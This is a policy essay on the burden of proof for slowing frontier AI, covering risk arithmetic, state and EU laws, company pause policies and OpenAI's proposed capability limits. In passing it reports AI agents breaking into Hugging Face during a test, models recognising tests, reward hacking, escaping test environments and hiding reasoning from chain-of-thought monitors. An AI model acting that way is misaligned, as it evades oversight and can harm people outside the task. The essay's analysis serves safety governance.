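Caution can also lead to deaths, since refusing a safe system would delay any cures it might bring. One of Wasil's readers noted that the FDA has sometimes kept safe and effective medicines from patients, and preferred aviation as a model because the industry seems competent and well regarded. Another acknowledged that the FDA has been criticized, for instance for approving a Covid vaccine later than Britain did, but expected AI regulators to face a dilemma more like the FDA's. Unnecessary caution about a drug can leave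 patients to die, while in aviation it mostly makes flights more expensive. If advanced AI would bring major medical advances, delaying it is more like delaying a drug.

### Splitting the burden

One participant in the debate about pausing AI proposed a compromise in which critics would first have to show that AI could be dangerous in principle, and developers would then have to show that each system is safe. The participant thought critics had already done their part. On this view, the builders of nuclear weapons should have been made responsible for preventing accidents once physicists had explained why the weapons were dangerous, without waiting for Hiroshima or even the first test explosion.

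The sceptic agreed that this made sense, but argued that it supported rules for particular systems rather than a general pause, which seemed to require proof that AI as a whole could be safe. Another participant replied that the difference was mostly wording. If a pause allows exceptions for systems that developers have shown to be safe, and a licensing system forbids development without official approval, both stop a company that has not yet made its case.

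The compromise works better for release than for research. A company may have to train and test a system before it can supply much evidence about it, and those steps can be dangerous too. Ball raised this problem in objecting to a ban, arguing that nobody can establish whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Approval in stages would help. A company could run a small experiment with modest evidence, but would need stronger evidence for a more powerful system or wider access.

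OpenAI has accepted a burden of this kind in principle. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

The proposal leaves open who would decide whether the safeguards were adequate. In August 2026, after OpenAI found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in a new model, Anthropic said its own most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic was both producing the evidence and judging whether it was sufficient.

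### Why a decision needs probabilities and costs

Some people think arguing about the burden of proof is a mistake. One forum writer complained that saying "the burden of proof is on you" ends a conversation by implying that the speaker has nothing to explain. The phrase also hides an assumption about what AI resembles. The burden seems to fall on critics if AI is like other new technologies, but on anyone who wants to do nothing if it is like an approaching asteroid. The writer would rather people say how likely they think the danger is, why they think so, and what would change their minds.

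A commenter objected that two people could then announce different probabilities and stop there. The burden of proof is a useful reminder that people who make a claim owe others an argument for it. It also helps institutions, which must assign the work of gathering evidence and decide what to allow in the meantime. But the strength of evidence required should depend on the probabilities and on how bad each possible mistake would be. For example, if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when it is more than 90 percent sure of guilt.

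The same approach can be applied to delay. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe, that a successful launch makes humanity safe, and that background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Launching now gives an 80 percent chance of success. If a year of work lowers the transition risk by *x*, waiting a year gives a chance of

0.999 × (0.8 + *x*),

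which equals 0.8 when *x* is about 0.0008. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the transition risk by 0.08 percentage points, from 20 to 19.92 percent. This is slightly less than the yearly background risk because a catastrophe during the wait makes a difference only in the 80 percent of cases where a launch would have succeeded.

The case for a slowdown depends on how much delay changes each risk. Supporters sometimes argue that waiting is justified simply because AI is a much greater danger than nuclear war or pandemics. But the relative size of the risks doesn't show whether waiting is justified, even in the example, where the transition risk is 200 times the yearly background risk.

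| Transition risk today | Transition risk after a year's delay | Chance of success if launched today | Chance of success after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.99% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| 20% | 18% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

A large transition risk can be a reason to launch now if waiting would not reduce it, and a small one can be a reason to wait if another year would halve it. (If a large risk will never fall, never launching might still be better, but that requires some other way to reduce background risk.)

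Nobody can measure a change of 0.08 percentage points in the risk from a technology that does not exist, but uncertain benefits still count. If a year of research has a 1 in 25 chance of cutting the risk by 2 points and otherwise achieves nothing, the expected cut is 0.08 points and the delay breaks even. An equal chance that the delay adds 2 points, for example by giving a careless rival the lead, would cancel that benefit. Requiring either side to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt would therefore rule out choices whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms.

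### What each side has to show

People who want to slow frontier AI need to give evidence that:

- a given delay would lower the transition risk by more than the background risk it adds, after allowing for rivals and stockpiled chips;
- researchers would have the computing power, access to models and staff to make use of the time;
- the slowdown has a realistic condition for ending.

People who want to continue at full speed need evidence that more time would add very little safety, or that waiting is more dangerous than the usual estimates of background risk suggest. Listing the diseases and wars that superintelligence might prevent is not enough, because a delayed system could still prevent most of those that would occur after the delay. They also need to explain why superintelligence would reduce those dangers.

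Developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems, so they have an additional duty to disclose test results, incidents and failed safety methods, including those that weaken the case for proceeding. Governments are better placed to estimate the danger from nuclear weapons and to find out what rival countries are doing. So it makes sense for developers and governments to divide the work of gathering evidence, whatever the rule for cases of doubt.

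### Does delay keep options open?

A common argument for waiting is that people can launch a system later but cannot undo a launch that kills everyone. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information.

Delay has option value only if people can learn something and would act on it. Suppose the transition risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 38 percent, an average of 20 percent, and a year of study would reveal which. People then launch if it is 2 percent, but spend another 20 years reducing it to 10 percent if it is 38 percent. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, their chance of success is about 93 percent, compared with 80 percent for launching at once. If they would launch after a year whatever the study found, and the transition risk had not fallen, their chance would be 79.9 percent.

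Waiting can also close off options, for example if a careful developer loses its lead or if enforcing the delay concentrates power in a way that is hard to reverse.

The argument is more convincing for gaining the ability to slow down, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". Tools for tracking chips or checking training runs let governments wait for better evidence before deciding whether to use them. But these tools cost money, and a government could misuse some of them for surveillance.

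### Would a pause become permanent?

The pauses of summer 2026 lasted weeks, although opponents of a pause sometimes argue that it would never end because officials could always ask for more evidence. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said it reviewed its work project by project, letting some research resume under new controls and requiring changes to the rest. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026).

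These cases show that a company can pause to deal with a particular problem and resume once it has done so. But they are weak evidence that a government ban would also be lifted. The companies chose when to resume and were losing ground to competitors while they waited. Officials would face less commercial pressure to lift a ban, and more blame if they approved a system that caused a disaster.

A 2025 statement from Tegmark's institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The sceptic in the pause debate had already given a reason to doubt that public opinion would follow the science. Australia was the only one of 20 places surveyed where at least as many people considered genetically modified food safe as unsafe, despite decades of research and a strong scientific consensus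 that it is safe. If people remained equally wary of superintelligence, a ban could outlast the danger that justified it. But people who would bear the risk may reasonably want a say even when scientists are satisfied.

How much this possibility should count depends on how much a pause reduces risk. Suppose the transition risk starts at 20 percent and safety work cuts it by about 9.5 percent of its remaining level each year. Suppose also that background risk is 0.1 percent a year and that a permanent pause would eventually end in catastrophe. A one-year pause is then worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 2 percent. For a ten-year pause, the limit is about 13 percent, because the transition risk falls much further. If humanity had a 50 percent chance of finding another route to safety during a permanent pause, the limits would rise to about 6 and 28 percent.

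A pause that expires unless lawmakers renew it is less likely to become permanent than one that ends only when officials approve. Carlsmith mentions expiry dates as one way to stop the institutions that enforce restraint from becoming entrenched. But the pause might expire while the danger was still high, so lawmakers would have to be willing to renew it.

### How high should the standard be?

Carlsmith supports a slowdown but warns against "very high absolute standards" for ending one, such as a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus. He also criticises advocates who suggest that a slowdown is worthwhile even if the risk from AI is 1 percent or less, without asking how fast that risk is falling. He argues that people should keep comparing the benefits of further delay with its drawbacks, because they remain exposed to other existential risks while they wait.

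Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. The table shows what would happen if people waited to meet this and other standards, assuming the transition risk starts at 20 percent and again falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year.

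| Highest transition risk allowed at launch | Wait | Chance of success with 0.1% background risk a year | Chance of success with 1% background risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 7 years | 89% | 84% |
| 5% | 14 years | 94% | 83% |
| 1% | 30 years | 96% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 53 years | 95% | 59% |
| 1 in 10 million | 145 years | 86% | 23% |

If the background risk is 0.1 percent, a 1 percent standard is close to the best choice, and even Price's limit is better than launching immediately. If the background risk is 1 percent, waiting to meet the 1 percent standard is worse than launching immediately. Requiring certainty would mean never launching.

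The best standard therefore depends on how much risk the world faces from sources other than AI and how productive safety research remains. But a standard that officials can change is easier to weaken under pressure. A company that wants to release a system has an incentive to exaggerate the dangers of waiting, and managers at the Challenger's booster contractor dropped their objection to launching after NASA complained about a delay. Regulators could reduce this problem by reviewing the standard at fixed intervals, using independent estimates of the other risks, instead of reconsidering it whenever a company has a system ready to release.

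## How laws and proposals assign the burden

Rules for dangerous technologies range from "allowed unless shown dangerous" to "forbidden unless shown safe". Liability law is close to the permissive end because a company can sell a product without first getting official approval. Licensing, which requires that approval, is at the strict end.

The frontier AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union are all closer to the permissive end. None requires a developer to prove a model is safe before building it. They rely on disclosure, risk assessments, audits and, in Europe, the power to intervene later. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would put more of the burden on developers.

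### Industries that require proof first

American law already requires prior proof of safety in at least three industries.

| Activity | What the company must show | To whom | Standard | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a new drug | That the drug is safe and works | Food and Drug Administration | Substantial evidence of benefit, and benefits that outweigh the risks | No sale |
| Carrying passengers in a new type of airliner | That the design meets detailed technical rules | Federal Aviation Administration | Catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable, about one in a billion flight hours | No passenger flights |
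| Building and running a nuclear reactor | That the plant will protect the public | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | No construction or operation |

The law often sets a lower bar for research than for sale. A drug company must send its plans to the FDA before the first human trial, but it can begin after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. An aircraft maker can fly prototypes under an experimental certificate. A nuclear company, however, generally needs a permit before it builds a reactor.

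Whether the rules for drugs or those for reactors suit AI better depends on when the danger begins. A failed drug trial harms a limited number of volunteers, so modest evidence is enough to start one. An AI system that escaped during training or testing could harm people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If escape is a serious danger, approval at release comes too late, and the rules for reactors are the better model.

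The strict default for drugs also reflects long experience. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, in part because regulators assume that candidates often don't work and often have serious safety problems. He wants agencies to be ready to relax that assumption if AI makes new drugs more predictable. Regulators would have to choose a default for superintelligence without comparable experience.

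### Four laws on frontier AI

| Law | What large developers must provide | Who receives it | Standard | Default for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety plan, risk summaries, and reports on new models and incidents | The public and state officials | The developer's own plan | Development and release go ahead |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The public and state officials | The developer's own plan | Development and release go ahead |
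| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The public, state officials and an auditor | Substantial compliance with the law's rules on safety plans | Development and release go ahead |
| EU AI Act | Model evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | The European Commission | Adequate assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Release goes ahead, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |

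Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes the main duties the law places on developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, post a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send risk assessments to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, the framework must describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards.

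California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks. This gives the frameworks some legal force, but developers decide what to promise in them. A developer that sets a low standard can meet it and release a dangerous model without breaking this part of the law.

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down, and would have forbidden the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety.

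The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers then replaced it with a version closer to California's. In the new text from the New York State Senate, lawmakers state that they intend to create more transparency and that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law leaves out an earlier requirement for third-party audits but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers also cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

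Illinois has restored the audit in a bill that also requires reports before developers deploy new or substantially modified frontier models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks the bill may begin a new phase of regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies disclose. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must also report whether the developer complied with the bill's section on safety frameworks and make recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm.

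The audit checks whether a company followed its safety framework, not whether its model is safe. If the framework promises two tests a year of whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check that the company ran both, but the company may pass even if the tests were too easy to reveal much. A yearly audit may also come long after a model is in use.

The EU AI Act gives officials more power over the model itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer then has to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but doesn't need a licence to train or release it. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can demand changes to the model, or restrict, withdraw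 or recall it. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so it may not cover some dangerous internal work.

Fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, that is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. A $1 million fine would hardly deter such a company.

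The state laws may also miss many powerful models. Illinois, like California, counts a model as frontier AI only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology report. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were relying on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger training runs, just as companies were finding other methods. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should cover more models.

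The main federal arrangements are voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers choose to share models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Neither requires developers to get approval before going ahead.

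### Bans and prior approval

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would reverse the default. To lift its proposed ban, supporters of building superintelligence would have to win both a broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

The statement names no body to judge whether these conditions are met, and how long the ban lasted would depend on what "consensus" meant. If it required agreement among 95 percent of AI researchers, a group of 6 percent who rejected superintelligence on principle could keep the ban in place forever. With a two-thirds threshold, the ban could end while a third of the field still expected a catastrophe. A treaty or law based on the statement would have to set the threshold and define who counts as an expert and how to measure public support.

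The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently, so only a new law could lift the ban, whatever the evidence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

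The bill's definition of superintelligence may be broader than the term suggests. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the bill's summary covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models may already be close to that. A company that misjudged whether the definition covered its system could face forced dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

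Safety cases let regulators require prior proof without listing every test in advance. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. An installation's operator must explain in writing how it has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The installation can't operate until the regulator accepts the case. The operator chooses the argument, so the rules can cover designs that officials did not foresee.

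This flexibility would suit AI, for which nobody can yet write a complete list of technical requirements. But an assessor of a superintelligent system would often have to rely on the developer's own research, whereas offshore inspectors know how fires spread and how often valves fail, and can tell when an operator has left out a practicable precaution. A third party could still reject a case with an obvious gap, such as a claim of safety that depends on the model not recognising when it is being tested.

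Amodei's proposals fall between disclosure and licensing. In June he called for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would have to submit to the tests, but the government could block a model only if it identified an unacceptable risk. This is a weaker requirement than aircraft certification, which he cites as a template.

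His November outline would shift more of the burden to companies. Diario TI reports that they would have to assess risks when they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they released it. Regulators could block any of these steps. A company near one of his capability thresholds would have to supply evidence of matching safety improvements or stop.

The details could easily weaken such a law. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress because he thought it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a system (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In the November essay, Amodei argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. He adds that complying with it should not protect companies from liability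 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Pauses that depend on tests

A conditional pause changes the default from proceeding to pausing when a test gives a worrying result. Companies have made promises of this kind, which *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls if-then commitments. A company might promise, for example, that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has safeguards that reliably block such help. The company can proceed freely until a model reaches that threshold, after which it must show that its safeguards work.

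The arrangement avoids a pause while models are harmless, but it relies on tests to detect dangerous abilities, and no pause begins if they miss one. The company usually designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was a prominent example. It committed the company to pause if a model's abilities required safeguards that were not yet in place. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version, which Calvin describes as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risk. The company can now weigh the risk and continue in cases where the earlier policy would have required it to stop for lack of evidence.

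Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company could hardly meet some of the strictest requirements. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It still provides for a delay if Anthropic is in the lead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

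The argument about competitors depends on how much a careful company influences them. Suppose two careless companies each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful one has a 2 percent chance, and the risks are independent. The total risk is about 11.6 percent. If the careful company stops and the others' risks stay the same, the total falls to about 9.8 percent. If its absence raises the risk from each of the others to 6 percent, the benefit disappears.

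Such a rise is possible, since a leading company can share safety methods and press others to adopt them. But the company has a strong commercial interest in believing this. The argument also gives it no reason to reject a commitment to stop if its main competitors also stop.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since the change. In November it postponed the initial training of its next model, and Amodei said the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with safety progress by January. He presented the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Outsiders have no promise to hold the company to if it resumes early.

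The state laws only partly fill this gap. According to Calvin, Anthropic was also the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, but that power doesn't cover promises that appear only in the developer's other policies.

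### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until people could better understand and monitor AI. He said this was urgent because AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and these might outpace progress in safety (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*).

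Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. One of their two principles is the requirement to demonstrate safeguards at each capability threshold. The other is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Proof of alignment would therefore not always be enough to continue, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

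Altman and Brockman want shared standards because careful companies would otherwise fall behind. They write that OpenAI accepted a real competitive disadvantage by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. But the plan leaves important parts of the burden undefined. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

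OpenAI's suggested yardstick for capability is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictions give lower numbers.

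In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as programming, which can greatly increase its abilities without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 reports these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index based on many tests.

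| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure. He adds that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, though Kaplan cautions that these models may be better at recognising tests.

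These objections count strongly against relying on loss alone, but OpenAI's Altman and Brockman would use it alongside other evaluations. Assessments of models that owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning would have to rely mainly on those other evaluations. Kaplan suggests general capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor.

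The safety side of the bargain may be harder to measure. OpenAI's first threshold depends on monitoring, and one current method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought when asked to. Developers might therefore find it harder to produce the required evidence as they approached the limit. Kaplan still thinks stronger monitoring models can help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment.

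### Can present evidence support strict standards?

Karnofsky argues that AI risk management is too immature for regulation like that of nuclear power, where operators routinely carry out extensive risk assessments. Many AI risks are poorly understood, so a detailed rule might require useless work and miss the real danger. Research alone could take decades to fix this. He would have companies try imperfect safety practices early, learn from the problems and revise them often, as they do with their products. He thinks critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they answer the important open questions.

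Recent work supports his view of the evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every situation, so researchers rely on limited tests and observations. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The tests still helped show which models behaved better, but such comparisons don't establish that any model has less than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the nonprofit evaluator METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

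Poor evidence makes numerical standards unreliable, including the AI Futures Project's monthly limit on risk, but it also makes it harder for developers to justify claims that their systems are safe. Learning by revising the rules is little help against a takeover that nobody can reverse. A company that is free to revise its own rules can also remove the strictest ones, as Anthropic's change of policy shows.

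Some binding rules need no precise estimate of risk. An inspector can check whether a company gave evaluators access, reported an incident within 72 hours or waited 60 days before using a model to build its successor. These requirements may not make a dangerous system safe, but they provide time and evidence for developing stricter rules later.

### Preparing to act later

Supporters of "radical optionality" want governments to invest heavily now in the ability to act quickly, while leaving open how far they will eventually restrict AI. Governments would hire expert staff, secure access to information about new models, develop tools to verify where chips are, and establish emergency legal powers. Developers could continue their work in the meantime, so the default would stay permissive until governments changed it in response to new evidence.

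Anthropic followed a milder version of this approach for several years. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too unclear for detailed laws, so Anthropic supported transparency laws and export controls on chips, partly to allow a faster response. By June 2026 he considered the risks clear enough for binding rules, citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He also worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

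Preparation is valuable because legislation is slow. Suppose clear evidence of danger appears 12 months before a developer could build a catastrophic system. A government that needs two years to pass a law and hire staff would act a year too late. A government that already had trained inspectors and the legal power to intervene might act within two months, leaving ten months for safety work or negotiations.

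The approach fails if the warning never comes, or if officials hesitate when it does. A government could make hesitation less likely by deciding in advance which findings would trigger a temporary halt, and by requiring a public vote to continue. It would have to accept some false alarms, and courts or legislators would need a way to stop officials from using emergency powers against companies they disliked.
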